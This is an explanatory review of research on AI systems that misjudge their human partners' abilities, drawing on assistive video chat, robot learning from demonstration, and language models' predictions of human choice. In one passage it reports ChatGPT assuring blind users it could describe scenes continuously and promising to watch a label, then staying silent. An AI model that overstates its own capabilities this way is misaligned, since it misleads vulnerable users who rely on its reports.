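# When AI systems overrate their human partners: misjudged abilities and missing common ground in human–AI teams

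## What the worry is and the terms needed to state it

An AI system that works with a person acts on an estimate of what that person can see, what they know, how quickly they can move, and whether they would notice a mistake. When the estimate is too high, the system gives the person work they cannot do, and the joint task can fail even though every instruction was correct in itself. A related failure occurs when the system treats a fact as known to both sides when it is not.

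An episode from *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025) shows how this happens. The researchers gave eight blind or low-vision people a phone running ChatGPT's live video mode, which answers spoken questions about what the camera shows, and accompanied them through everyday tasks in unfamiliar surroundings. One participant, a 58-year-old woman, is blind in her right eye and relies on a magnifier to see with her left. She asked for help finding the front door. ChatGPT answered that the main entrance should be straight ahead, past the seating area, and told her to look for glass doors. She replied that she couldn't necessarily see the glass doors and asked for another landmark. ChatGPT then directed her towards a bright area. She walked to the light, listening for people coming in, and reached the entrance.

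The first answer described the building well enough for a sighted visitor to follow easily. It failed because it relied on eyesight she did not have, and the exchange recovered only because she knew what she could not see and said so. The study was small, and OpenAI released the feature in December 2024, so the episode illustrates a type of error but does not show how often current assistants make it.

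### One sentence in a paper about wisdom

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2025) stated the worry in general terms in *Imagining and building wise machines*, a preprint by psychologists and computer scientists on what AI would need to be wise as well as clever. They wrote that cooperative AI "could overestimate the abilities of humans or lack common ground", and gave a shared emotional system as an example of the common ground it might lack.

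They base their argument on metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own ways of thinking. On their account, wisdom is what people use to handle problems that calculation can't settle. It includes object-level strategies, such as rules of thumb, stories about how events will unfold and formal procedures, which produce possible answers. People use metacognitive strategies to manage these by finding the information a strategy needs, choosing between strategies that conflict and checking whether the result makes sense. In one of the paper's examples, a world-class cardiologist shows wisdom by recognising that a much more junior colleague knows more about the patient's history than she does, and consulting him.

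Cooperation needs the same kind of management. Each side has to predict the other, and people do this by imagining themselves in the other's place or by reasoning from a theory, such as the assumption that the other person is rational. Both methods require knowing what the other party can do, and Johnson and colleagues treat finding this out as a function of metacognition.

They do not explain why an AI should overrate its partner rather than underrate it, but the differences between AIs and people suggest a reason. Imagining oneself in another's place works between people because they are built much alike. An AI that assumed its partner shared its abilities would credit the partner with its own memory, reading speed or view through the camera. The assumption of rationality also sets a standard that real people often fail to meet.

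The sentence remains a conjecture. It is worded with "could" and has no citation, and the paper presents no experiment on the point, so evidence for or against it has to come from other work. Johnson and colleagues published the final version as an opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026. Apart from a comma, the sentence is the same there as in the May 2025 preprint, and it still has no citation.

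### Human models, theory of mind and common ground

A *human model* is an AI system's estimate of what a person knows, wants, perceives and can do. An explicit one might be a number in a program for how long drivers take to react. An implicit one may be only a regularity in the system's behaviour. For example, an assistant that tells everybody to look for the glass doors behaves as if everybody could see them. The term does not imply that the system holds a belief about anyone. To *overrate* a person is to act on a human model that overestimates their perception, knowledge, rationality, skill or speed.

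*Theory of mind*, a term from psychology, is the ability to work out another agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. It covers less than a human model does. ChatGPT described the door the woman wanted, so it had her goal right, but it misjudged her eyesight. A system could therefore do well on tests of theory of mind and still overrate the people it works with. The "team model" from research on teams is closer to a human model. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) describes it as shared knowledge of the members' knowledge and skills.

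*A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) defines *common ground* as the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties to a conversation share, and their awareness that they share them. The awareness matters as much as the knowledge. In the ChatGPT study, Chang and colleagues found that participants learned to tell the assistant they were visually impaired, but it never fully adapted. The user then has good reason to think that both sides know about the impairment, but the assistant's next instruction may ignore it. That could be worse than not mentioning the impairment at all, because the user may stop guarding against directions meant for sighted people.

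Overrating and missing common ground often occur together, but one can occur without the other. A system might accurately estimate its partner's eyesight while the partner doesn't know that it has. The partner will then waste effort explaining, or distrust directions that suit them.

### What an AI can overrate, and where the estimate sits

The three abilities that matter most are perceiving, verifying and doing. The glass doors example concerns perceiving. Verifying means checking whether something the machine has produced or claimed is right. Here too ChatGPT asked too much of its users. Chang and colleagues report that it asked people who could not see to confirm things visually, or suggested that they find a sighted person to help.

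Doing covers skill, strength and speed. When a man blind from birth asked ChatGPT to read the label on a chocolate bar, it asked him to angle the bar slightly to reduce the glare. He did not know how. When told to tilt it away from the light, he did, but he had to ask whether the result was any better. He could tilt the bar but could not see the glare, so the failure of doing was caused by a failure of perceiving. A driver who gets too few seconds to take back control of the car is a clearer example of a failure of doing.

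The distinction matters because people notice some of these errors more easily than others. People who cannot see a landmark or carry out a movement usually know it and can object, as both of these participants did. People who cannot verify an answer may not know to object, because they cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one.

The estimate can be in the running model (the system as it operates in a given conversation), in its training setup or in the designer's specification. If it is in the running model, the person may be able to correct it by talking. But the estimate can also be set earlier, during training. If developers train an assistant with a simulated partner who follows every instruction perfectly, the assistant is never exposed to the consequences of asking too much. A user's remark may then change the next reply, but it doesn't change the underlying habit.

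The ChatGPT app provides an example of the designer's specification. When a user entered video mode, the phone displayed a warning against using live navigation or making decisions that could affect health or safety. The text flashed by quickly, and screen readers, which speak on-screen text aloud, could not read it. The people who built the app designed the warning for users who could see it and read it in time. That assumption was part of the design, regardless of what text the language model would have produced about a user's eyesight.

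Transcripts seldom show which of these sources is responsible. A phrase like "glass doors" could come from an estimate the system formed during the conversation, or from a habit it learned from text that sighted people wrote for one another. Chang and colleagues observed what the system said but did not examine its training.

### The converse error

Researchers have paid far more attention to people who overrate AI than to the reverse. *Automation bias* is a person's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) use the term *overreliance* for much the same behaviour, where people treat a system's suggestions as strong guidelines and do not look for further information.

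Machines can encourage it by overstating what they can do. One participant in the ChatGPT study said he would rotate a spice bottle and asked ChatGPT to tell him when the main label became readable. It agreed, then stayed silent while he turned the bottle all the way round. Six of the eight participants asked whether ChatGPT could describe the scene continuously. It assured them that it could, but they found out by trying that it could not.

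Overrating a person and overrating a machine are separate errors, and either can occur alone. An assistant might judge its user's eyesight correctly, for example, and the user might still trust it too much. The two errors are more dangerous together. ChatGPT once told the woman from the opening episode that there was a staircase behind her, but the researchers' video showed none. Suppose a user takes such a statement on trust, while the assistant's wording leaves it to the user to look before stepping. Each then relies on the other to check the floor, which the user cannot do and the assistant has not done. The errors can also sustain each other, because a person who trusts the machine too much will not object, and an objection is often the only sign the machine gets that its model of the person is wrong.

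### How human–AI teams perform on average

If such errors were common and serious, they should affect the results of human–AI teams. The broadest measurement of those results is a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which statistically pools experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments and 370 effects. Each experiment had to measure the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together.

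They use Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures the typical spread of the scores. A value of −0.23 means the team's average score is a little under a quarter of a standard deviation below that of whatever it is compared with.

| Comparison | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the better of human or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
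| Team against the human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 to +0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two, decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Team against the better of the two, creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |

So the AI helped people on average, but the combination did worse than the better partner alone. The losses came in decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options. Creation tasks, where participants produced open-ended content, showed a gain, but it was based on only 34 effects and was not statistically different from zero. The difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Results varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any one team's performance.

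Relative skill made the largest difference. Teams beat both partners when the human was better alone (*g* = +0.46) but did worse than the AI when the AI was better alone (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with work by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same experimental design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. In classifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people alone reached 81% and the team 90%. The suggested explanation is that people who are worse at a task are also worse at telling when to trust the AI.

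This matters for verifying because the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input in more than 95% of the systems studied. If the explanation holds, a person who is right 55% of the time lacks the ability to sort good advice from bad, and the experimenters overrated that person by designing the system to give them the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues offer the explanation as a hypothesis and did not test it.

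Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) later reanalysed the same 74 studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that most gave participants no chance to learn how good the AI was. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only ten studies included conditions with such feedback. Those conditions tended to show better results, with an estimate of +0.12 compared with −0.17 without feedback, though neither estimate was clearly different from zero.

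The contrast was sharper when the AI also explained its output. Explanations were associated with a clear loss when participants got no feedback (−0.31) and a probable gain when they did (+0.30, with an interval from −0.18 to +0.48). Berger and colleagues take this to mean that explanations help mainly when people can learn to verify the AI's reliability. No study in the set varied feedback experimentally, so the pattern is a correlation, but it suggests that the average was poor partly because participants in some experiments had to judge the AI's advice without a way to learn how.

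Neither analysis isolates the error that Johnson and colleagues had in mind. Poelitz and colleagues cite the meta-analysis as a sign that missing common ground does measurable harm, but Vaccaro and colleagues did not measure common ground or test any factor that recorded what the AI assumed about its partner. A team's score may drop in the same way whether the person follows bad advice, ignores good advice or never understood the task. To isolate the effect of overrating, an experimenter would have to keep the person and the task fixed and change only the machine's model of the person.

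## How a wrong model of a person's abilities misleads a machine

Robotics research comes closest to isolating the effect of overrating a person, because a robot's model of a human is often a formula that researchers can change while keeping the person and the task the same. The robot uses this model to infer what someone wants from what they do, and to predict what they will do next. A robot that overrates someone can therefore mistake something the person can't do for something they don't want to do, or prepare for an action the person never takes.

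### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Most people can't program a robot, but they can show it a task by guiding its arm or steering it with a joystick. The robot then looks for the goal that best explains the movements, in the form of a reward function, a rule that scores possible courses of action. Engineers call this inverse reinforcement learning because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a machine starts with a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well.

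The search uses Bayes' rule. The robot begins with a prior probability for each goal the person might have. After a demonstration, it multiplies each prior by a likelihood, the probability that a person with that goal would have shown exactly this movement. It then rescales the results to add up to one. A goal gains probability if the demonstration is more likely under that goal than under the others on average.

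To calculate a likelihood, the robot needs a human model. The usual choice is the *Boltzmann-rational model*, also called noisily rational, which treats a person as choosing better options more often without always choosing the best:

P(demonstration | goal) = exp(β × reward of the demonstration) ÷ sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

The parameter β (beta) describes how reliably the person picks good options. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is very large they almost always choose the best option.

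The options in the denominator form the *choice set*, the actions that this person is able to take. A demonstration is informative only when compared with those options. Someone who spills three quarters of a cup of coffee has done badly if they could have spilled none, but well if the only alternative was to spill all of it.

The robot cannot observe the choice set, so the designer has to assume one. As Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) point out in *I Know What You Meant*, work on inverse reinforcement learning has traditionally included every movement the robot can physically make. A designer who does this overrates the person before they start using the joystick.

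### The coffee cup

Jonnavittula and Losey imagine an inexperienced user who steers an assistive robot arm with a joystick and wants it to carry a cup of coffee upright. The arm has many joints to coordinate, and even the user's best attempt spills 75% of the coffee. The following numbers are added to their example for illustration.

Suppose the user can spill only 75% or 100% of the coffee, and shows the robot the 75% spill. The robot assigns equal prior probabilities to two possible goals, keeping the coffee in the cup and spilling it. The reward is the share of coffee kept under the first goal and the share spilled under the second. Let β be 5.

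The first robot assumes that the user could have spilled 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. If the user wants the cup upright, the demonstration has a reward of 0.25, and exp(5 × 0.25) is 3.49. The same calculation for all five options gives a total of 207.6, so the likelihood is 3.49 ÷ 207.6, or 1.7%. If the user wants to spill, the demonstration has a reward of 0.75, and exp(5 × 0.75) is 42.5. The total is the same, so the likelihood is 20.5%. With equal priors, the probability that the user wants to spill is 20.5 ÷ (20.5 + 1.7), or about 92%.

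A robot with the true choice set compares the demonstration only with spilling everything. For a user who wants the cup upright, the likelihood of the demonstration is 3.49 ÷ (3.49 + 1), about 78%. For a user who wants to spill, it is 42.5 ÷ (42.5 + 148.4), about 22%. The robot now assigns a 78% probability to the user wanting the cup upright.

| Spills the robot assumes were possible | Likelihood if the user wants the cup upright | Likelihood if the user wants to spill | Conclusion |
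|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% | 1.7% | 20.5% | 92% for spilling |
| 75 or 100% (the truth) | 77.7% | 22.3% | 78% for upright |
| 75% only | 100% | 100% | 50% for each |

The rows use the same movement, priors and β, and differ only in the robot's assumption about what the user could have done.

Repeating the demonstration makes the error worse. After a second identical attempt, the robot that overrates the user is 99% sure that the user wants to spill, while the robot with the true choice set is 92% sure that the user wants the cup upright.

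Treating the user as less reliable doesn't solve the problem either. With the full range of options, the odds in favour of spilling are exp(β ÷ 2) to 1. Lowering β from 5 to 1 reduces the robot's confidence in the wrong goal from 92% to 62%, but the robot still favours it. The preference disappears only at β = 0, where the robot learns nothing from any demonstration. The model wrongly assumes that this user could have done better, so it treats the spill as a random slip.

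### Why guessing low can be safer

A robot will never know a person's choice set exactly, so Jonnavittula and Losey ask whether it should overestimate or underestimate that set. To get a clear answer, they make three idealised assumptions. The person is perfectly rational (infinite β) and always shows the best option they are capable of. The robot's assumed choice set includes whatever the person has just shown. No two trajectories (the paths the robot can follow) earn the same reward.

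Under these assumptions, the likelihood of a demonstration for a given goal is 1 if it is the best option in the assumed set for that goal, and 0 if another option is better. Each demonstration therefore either leaves a goal possible or rules it out.

A robot that overestimates the person adds options to the true choice set, and it keeps only the goals under which the demonstration is better than every other option. The added options can eliminate goals that would have survived a comparison with the true set, but they can't restore any. Because the same number of goals or fewer remain, the robot is at least as confident as one using the true set, and often more confident than it should be. In the worst case, an added option is better than the demonstration under the person's real goal, so the robot eliminates that goal and puts all its probability on a wrong one.

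A robot that underestimates a person considers fewer options than the person has, so it may rule out fewer goals. It never rules out the real goal, because an option that is the best of everything the person can do is also the best of any smaller set that contains it. But it may fail to rule out wrong goals, leaving it less confident than the evidence would allow. In the worst case, the assumed set contains only the demonstration, and the robot learns nothing because the demonstration is then the best option under every goal, as in the last row of the table.

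So a robot that overestimates a person's abilities can become certain of the wrong goal, while one that underestimates them can at worst learn nothing from the demonstration. This holds only if the person is perfectly rational. With β = 5, a user who can produce all five results and wants to empty the cup will spill only 75% on about one attempt in five. A robot that believes they can spill only 75% or 100% will then wrongly conclude that they probably want the cup upright. The proofs also don't cover a robot that errs in both directions, such as one that overestimates how steady a user's hand is and underestimates how far they can reach.

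People who are teaching a robot try to show their best, so the robot may not learn the full choice set by waiting to see everything the user can do. Suppose a user can either tilt the cup or flip it over, and β is 5. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that even after 50 demonstrations, the chance that the robot has seen a flip is at most 29%.

Their algorithm instead generates alternatives that the user could almost certainly have produced. It slightly distorts each demonstration, as if the user's hand had slipped on the joystick. It also creates versions with fewer commands and versions in which the commands change less. These alternatives tend to spill more coffee than the user did, so the comparison suggests that the user was trying to keep the cup upright.

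The researchers first tested the algorithm on simulated people with limited abilities. In one task, the simulated person steered around lava but could see only a short distance. In others, the person could not change commands quickly while balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft, or could steer only one of three race cars at a time. Compared with a robot that knew which options the person had, robots that assumed every option was available were overconfident, and robots that assumed too few were overcautious. The new algorithm could still use the simulated people's flawed demonstrations to infer what they wanted.

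In the user study, ten Virginia Tech students used a two-axis joystick to steer a robot arm with seven joints. They gave three to five demonstrations of each of three tasks, which the researchers had made impossible to perform properly. In one task, the arm had to rotate around an obstacle, but participants could control only the position of its gripper. In another, participants stacked a marker while random noise disturbed the arm's movements. In the third, a coffee task, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup.

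The researchers then gave the demonstrations to three learning methods. The standard method assumed that participants could have shown anything, and it learned to copy their mistakes. A second method compared the demonstrations only with randomly distorted versions. The third, the full algorithm, estimated the participants' goals most accurately and produced behaviour closest to what they wanted. Participants also rated it significantly higher than both alternatives (p < .01).

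The methods differed mainly in what they assumed the person could have done, so this is close to the comparison that the average results of human–AI teams could not provide. The evidence is still narrow, because the participants were students with artificial limitations, while the method is meant for people with disabilities. The method also needs tuning that may depend on the environment.

### When people avoid a gamble

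A robot also needs a model of its human partner to predict what the partner will do next. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) describes a self-driving car waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. The light is yellow and a human driver is approaching. If the car expects the driver to stop and the driver speeds up instead, they may crash.

When outcomes are uncertain, the noisily rational model calculates each option's expected reward by multiplying the reward of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. It then predicts that a person is more likely to choose the option with the higher expected reward. With two options, it can never predict that most people will choose the one with the lower expected reward, yet people often do. Kwon and colleagues give the example of a choice between a certain $100 and an 80% chance of $130. The gamble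 is worth $104 on average, but people tend to take the $100.

They compared this model with one they call risk-aware, based on cumulative prospect theory from behavioural economics. It adjusts rewards and probabilities to reflect how people seem to perceive them. A gain of R counts as R to the power α, where α is between 0 and 1, so the second hundred dollars adds less than the first. Losses have their own exponent and a weight for how much more they matter than gains. The model also overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. It then applies the Boltzmann formula to the adjusted values.

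In an online survey, 30 people imagined driving a rental car back to the agency and approaching a yellow light. If they ran a red light they would get a $500 ticket, but if they stopped they would pay a fine for returning the car late. The chance of the light turning red was either 95% or 5%. The researchers also varied how much participants knew about this chance and whether they had to answer within eight seconds.

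Most participants chose to stop in every condition, although at 5% this was the worse choice on average. In trials where one option was clearly better, they chose it 93% of the time, so carelessness alone does not explain this. The risk-aware model predicted their answers better than the noisily rational model, scoring −5.7 against −3.3 on a logarithmic measure of prediction error, where lower is better. At 95% the two models did not differ significantly, so the risk-aware model's advantage came from the cases where people stopped when they should have gone.

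The second task was to build a tower of cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points and never fell. An unstable tower earned 105 points but fell 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. The noisily rational robot therefore predicted that people would build the unstable one. A small adjustment to the rewards reverses this prediction. For example, if each reward is raised to the power α = 0.9 and the probabilities stay the same, the stable tower is worth 14.8 and the unstable tower is worth 20% of 65.9, or 13.2.

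Most of the 50 people who answered an online version chose the stable tower, and the risk-aware model again matched their answers much better (−8.7 against −1.3). This result is weaker than it looks because Kwon and colleagues scored the models on the same choices they had used to fit them, and the risk-aware model has five extra parameters. They acknowledge that this model could overfit when data are scarce.

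A laboratory test with ten people provides better evidence, because it measured what happened when a robot acted on each model. After ten practice rounds, each participant built one tower with each version of the robot. People built the stable tower in 75% of trials. The noisily rational robot kept reaching for the cup that suited the unstable tower and got in their way. One participant complained that "it tried to pick up the cup I wanted to grab". With the risk-aware robot, people finished sooner and the arm moved a shorter distance (p < .05 for both). They also felt the work was more efficient, but their preference for this robot fell just short of statistical significance.

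The noisily rational robot overrated its partners in the sense that it expected them to maximise their average score, and as a result the two got in each other's way by reaching for the same cup. But the towers differed by only one point on average, and someone who prefers a certain 20 points may just dislike gambling. In that case, their reasoning was sound and the robot was wrong about their taste for risk, though this mistake would lead to the same conflict.

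An optimistic human model can also do less harm if the robot corrects it quickly. In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2016), Liu, Hamrick and colleagues asked 196 online participants to complete sets of jobs with virtual robots. All the robots planned as if the person would behave optimally from that point on. One kept its plan unless it became unworkable. Another replanned whenever the person reached a goal, which made the team 0.52 seconds faster on average. A third guessed the person's next goal from their movements and replanned before they got there. This saved a further 0.47 seconds, even though the guess was wrong about 27% of the time.

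Liu and colleagues suggest that frequent replanning limits the damage because the robot soon abandons a plan that the person isn't following. They did not test a robot with a more realistic model of the person, so the experiment can't show how much harm the optimism still did. Participants chose each job with a click and an avatar carried it out, so the robots could overrate people's planning but could not assign them a job they were unable to do.

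### Estimating reliability during the task

In the studies of goals and towers, the human model was in place before the robot began to work with anyone, but it can also change as evidence comes in. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) let a robot estimate β together with the person's goal. If one of the goals on its list explains a movement well, the robot gives that goal a high probability and a high β. If none of them does, the robot spreads the probability across all the goals at the lowest values of β, a sign that the person may care about something that isn't on the list.

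Researchers asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard to a table. The robot's list of possible goals covered the efficiency of the movement, the cup's distance from the table and its distance from a laptop. When participants tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot identified this goal with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not on the list, the robot correctly found that none of its goals fitted.

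The method failed with some demonstrations when the participants started from a different position, although the arm's start and end points stayed the same. Some of the paths that kept the cup away from the person now also kept it away from the laptop. Protecting the laptop was on the robot's list of possible explanations and fit these paths, so the robot inferred with high confidence that this was the participants' goal, and nothing indicated that it needed another explanation.

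Another test shows how a designer's idea of good performance can make people look less reliable than they are. Participants had to keep the cup close to the table. Under the robot's scoring rule, the best way to do this was to lower the cup immediately and move it just above the surface. Most people lowered it gradually, which seemed natural to them. Their demonstrations therefore scored poorly, and the robot needed to combine all 12 to identify the goal clearly.

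Bobu and colleagues also developed a faster version for when a person pushes the robot to correct it. The robot compares the push with the smallest one that would have had the same effect on the features in its model. A lot of apparently wasted effort suggests that the person was trying to change something else, so the robot learns less from the push.

They tested this version with 12 more participants. When the correction concerned a feature missing from the robot's list, such as the angle of the cup, the robot that estimated β ended up closer to the desired behaviour than one with a fixed β (p = .001). When the feature was on the list, the two did not differ significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the robot that estimated β, but they did not rate it significantly better at doing the task as they wanted.

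β may be low because the person is clumsy, or because the robot is missing the goal that explains a competent movement. β also does not identify particular things that a person can't do. In the coffee example, a lower β would make the robot less sure that the user wanted to spill, but would not show that the user was unable to keep the cup level.

Some robots instead keep a running estimate of how willing a person is to help. In *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025), after a user refused twice, a robot called MICoBot lowered its estimate of the user's chance of helping to 5%. The robot then explained that it could not use scissors, the user agreed to the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 80%. A person may refuse because they are unwilling or because they are unable, and this kind of estimate does not distinguish between the two.

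### Learning what a partner can do

A robot can also infer the choice set instead of committing to a high or low guess. Suppose the robot in the coffee example initially thinks it equally likely that the user can produce all five results or only the two worst. It then sees the same single demonstration, a 75% spill. Combining the four likelihoods from the first two rows of the table gives a 65% probability that the user wants the cup upright and an 82% probability that their abilities are limited. This spill suggests limited abilities because a person with full control would seldom spill exactly 75%, whichever goal they had.

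Two 2026 studies infer ability this way but simplify the problem by telling the robot the goal. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) describe a partner by a list of yes-or-no abilities, such as whether the partner can pick up objects in the kitchen. The robot watches a joint task and generates hundreds of possible lists. It simulates how the team would have acted under each list and keeps the lists whose simulations resemble what happened. It can then use the result to plan a different task with the same partner.

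In a simulated household with 20 abilities, the method identified the partner's abilities almost perfectly within five tasks. At first the simulated partner had to correct about 75% of the robot's actions. That share fell below 30% with a partner who could do most things and below 5% with one who could do much less. A robot that always assumed its partner could do everything never improved.

In Overcooked, a cooking game that proved harder, the robot learned to give its simulated partner fewer impossible jobs, but the partner still had to correct the robot's actions about as often in two of the three cases. Several plans worked equally well, so the robot could not predict which one the partner would follow just from knowing what the partner could do.

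Inferring the abilities of real people was even harder. Tisnikar and colleagues recorded 225 games by 15 participants under rules that barred certain actions, and tested whether their method could work out the restrictions. The basic version often rejected the correct answer because people did not play as its planner predicted. A revised version compared each possible list of abilities with many ways of playing. This reduced the error for the three types of restriction from 0.49, 0.75 and 0.46 to about 0.29, 0.39 and 0.27.

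These figures appear to be the share of the ten abilities that the method got wrong. If so, the method has much room for improvement. One group of games barred participants from handling any of the three vegetables. A robot that assumed full ability would have been wrong about three of the ten abilities, an error of 0.30, and the revised method scored 0.29. The measure also doesn't distinguish crediting people with abilities they lack from denying them abilities they have. Participants played with an assistant that did not use the method, so the study doesn't show whether the estimates would have helped them.

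The other study, *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), examines how one partner can hide another's limitations. A simulated robot watches two others carry an object together, then replaces one of them. The remaining robot has a physical limitation, such as a joint that cannot move quickly. Its original partner may have compensated so well that the object moved normally. The observer therefore examines both robots' actions, because one robot's extra work is evidence of what the other could not do.

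Ye and colleagues use a version of the Boltzmann model in which the goal is known and each possible limitation gives a different choice set. In the simplest of three carrying tasks, the observer considers 2,665 possible limitations on the direction in which its partner can push. In all three tasks, the method performed nearly as well as a robot that knew the true limitation. But the simulated robots chose their actions according to the same kind of model that the method uses to interpret them. The study involved no people, who would fit that model less closely. Still, the problem it addresses could easily arise with people. For example, a robot that watches a patient drink while a nurse steadies the cup might conclude that the patient can drink without help.

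### The costs of guessing too low

The case for guessing low about people's abilities is based on only one kind of loss, learning the wrong goal. A robot that underrates people may give them help they don't need, take decisions away from them or leave them without practice. Those losses could outweigh the benefit, particularly for people who use an assistive robot to become more independent.

In the household simulation, Tisnikar and colleagues tested a pessimistic robot that assumed its partner lacked an ability until it saw the partner use it. This robot took longer to learn what its partner could do than one that inferred abilities, and its plans agreed less with the partner's. Handling a plate or bowl takes the robot four times as much effort as it takes the person, so if the robot wrongly assumes the person can't do it, the team can't give the task to the member who would do it more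 easily.

In Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of experiments with people, teams did better than either partner alone when the person was more skilled than the AI. A system that underrated such a person and took over their decisions could lose that gain.

The loss of autonomy shows in how a cautious robot handles corrections. Bobu and colleagues suggest that an assistive robot may discard a correction it can't explain. This keeps it from learning the wrong lesson, but the person who pushed the cup upright for a good reason still has a tilted cup. Because of a gap in its own list, the robot has ignored someone who knew what they wanted. Bobu and colleagues also propose that the robot could stop and ask, which takes time but leaves the decision with the person.

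But people don't always want more control. Liu and colleagues mention earlier manufacturing research in which workers preferred robots to take the lead and give instructions when the schedule was set in advance. An instruction can respect a person's abilities if it asks for something they can do.

Underrating people could plausibly also erode their skills, but this takes longer to appear, and the experiments described here did not measure it. If a robot takes over a job because it underrates the person's ability, the person gets no practice and the robot gets no evidence of its error. The person's ability could eventually fall to the level the robot had estimated. Overrating is more often noticed, because a person who can't do a job will usually fail visibly unless somebody else compensates.

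Whether a robot should lean towards overrating or underrating a person's ability therefore depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone can reverse it. A robot interpreting a clumsy demonstration can reasonably assume low ability, because the person can always give another. It has less reason to do so when deciding who should do the washing-up, because letting the person try carries little risk and shows what they can do.

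## What language models assume about people

Unlike the robots, a language model contains no explicit formula for how people behave, so researchers describe a person's situation to it, ask what the person will do, and compare the answer with what real people did. Most of these experiments test predictions about how rationally people act, such as how they weigh gambles or reason about opponents. A smaller group tests predictions about skill, such as whether students will answer exam questions correctly. None tests predictions about what people can see or hear, so an instruction to look for the glass doors may have a cause that these experiments don't cover.

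### Predicting other people's gambles

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used choices13k, a dataset of people's choices between two gambling machines. (This is a different group from the Liu and colleagues who tested virtual robots.) One machine might pay $5 for certain, and the other $10 half the time. The dataset has 13,006 such problems, and at least 15 people answered each. The researchers used 9,831 of the problems, leaving out those that hid the probabilities or gave participants no feedback.

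Researchers asked five models from 2024 to predict which machine a person would choose. In one version of the prompt, the models were told to answer immediately, and in the other, to think step by step first, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. The researchers then compared the predictions with people's real choices and with the simple rule of always picking the machine with the higher expected value. A correlation of 1 means two sets of answers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

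| Predictions with step-by-step prompting | Correlation with the expected-value rule | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 |

People's choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with the expected-value rule, so GPT-4o predicted that people would follow the rule far more closely than they did. Its predictions still correlated better with people's choices than the rule did (0.61 against 0.48), which means that when GPT-4o departed from the rule, it tended to move towards what people chose.

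The overrating depended on the models reasoning before they answered. When they had to answer immediately, the correlation with the rule fell to 0.41 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.28 for GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of human choice to GPT-4 Turbo's quick answers. The best fit was a mixture in which the odds usually counted at about their true value but were sometimes ignored. Assuming that people ignore the odds underrates them, because people do pay attention to odds.

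The researchers also asked GPT-4o to make the same predictions for a monkey. With step-by-step prompting, these predictions followed the rule less closely than its predictions for people did (a correlation of about 0.87, down from 0.97), but they matched real human choices better (about 0.63, up from 0.54). The figures for people come from runs that gave the decision maker an age and a sex, which made little difference. GPT-4o could therefore predict less rational behaviour when the prompt described an animal.

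The gap between 0.94 and 0.48 probably overstates the error. The researchers told GPT-4o that the person chose "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which encourages calculating expected value. The comparison is also uneven because GPT-4o answered each problem with A or B, and such answers can match an all-or-nothing rule completely. The human figure uses the share of people who chose each machine, which can match the rule completely only if everyone agrees. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for percentages instead, its correlation with the rule fell to 0.85, still far above 0.48.

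Following the rule is not always rational either. According to the prompt, participants received a tenth of their winnings as a bonus but paid nothing if they lost. Suppose one machine always pays $5 and the other is equally likely to win or lose $20. The first has the higher expected value, $5 against zero. But it earns a bonus of 50 cents, while the second earns $2 half the time and nothing otherwise, or $1 on average. A participant who chose the second machine would count as irrational despite choosing the higher average bonus.

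One number in the appendix conflicts with the main result: GPT-4o's correlation with the rule is listed as 0.54, although the same settings gave 0.94 elsewhere. This looks like a copying error, because the appendix also lists 0.54 as the correlation with human choices, and the runs with different ages and sexes all gave at least 0.96.

### People make the same assumption

Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse problem of working out what someone wants from what they chose. They adapted an experiment by Jern, Lucas and Kemp in which participants ranked 47 choices between bags of coloured sweets by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular colour. For example, taking a bag with one black sweet over a bag with four sweets of other colours is strong evidence of liking black, but taking a bag with a black sweet when it is the only bag on offer is no evidence of that.

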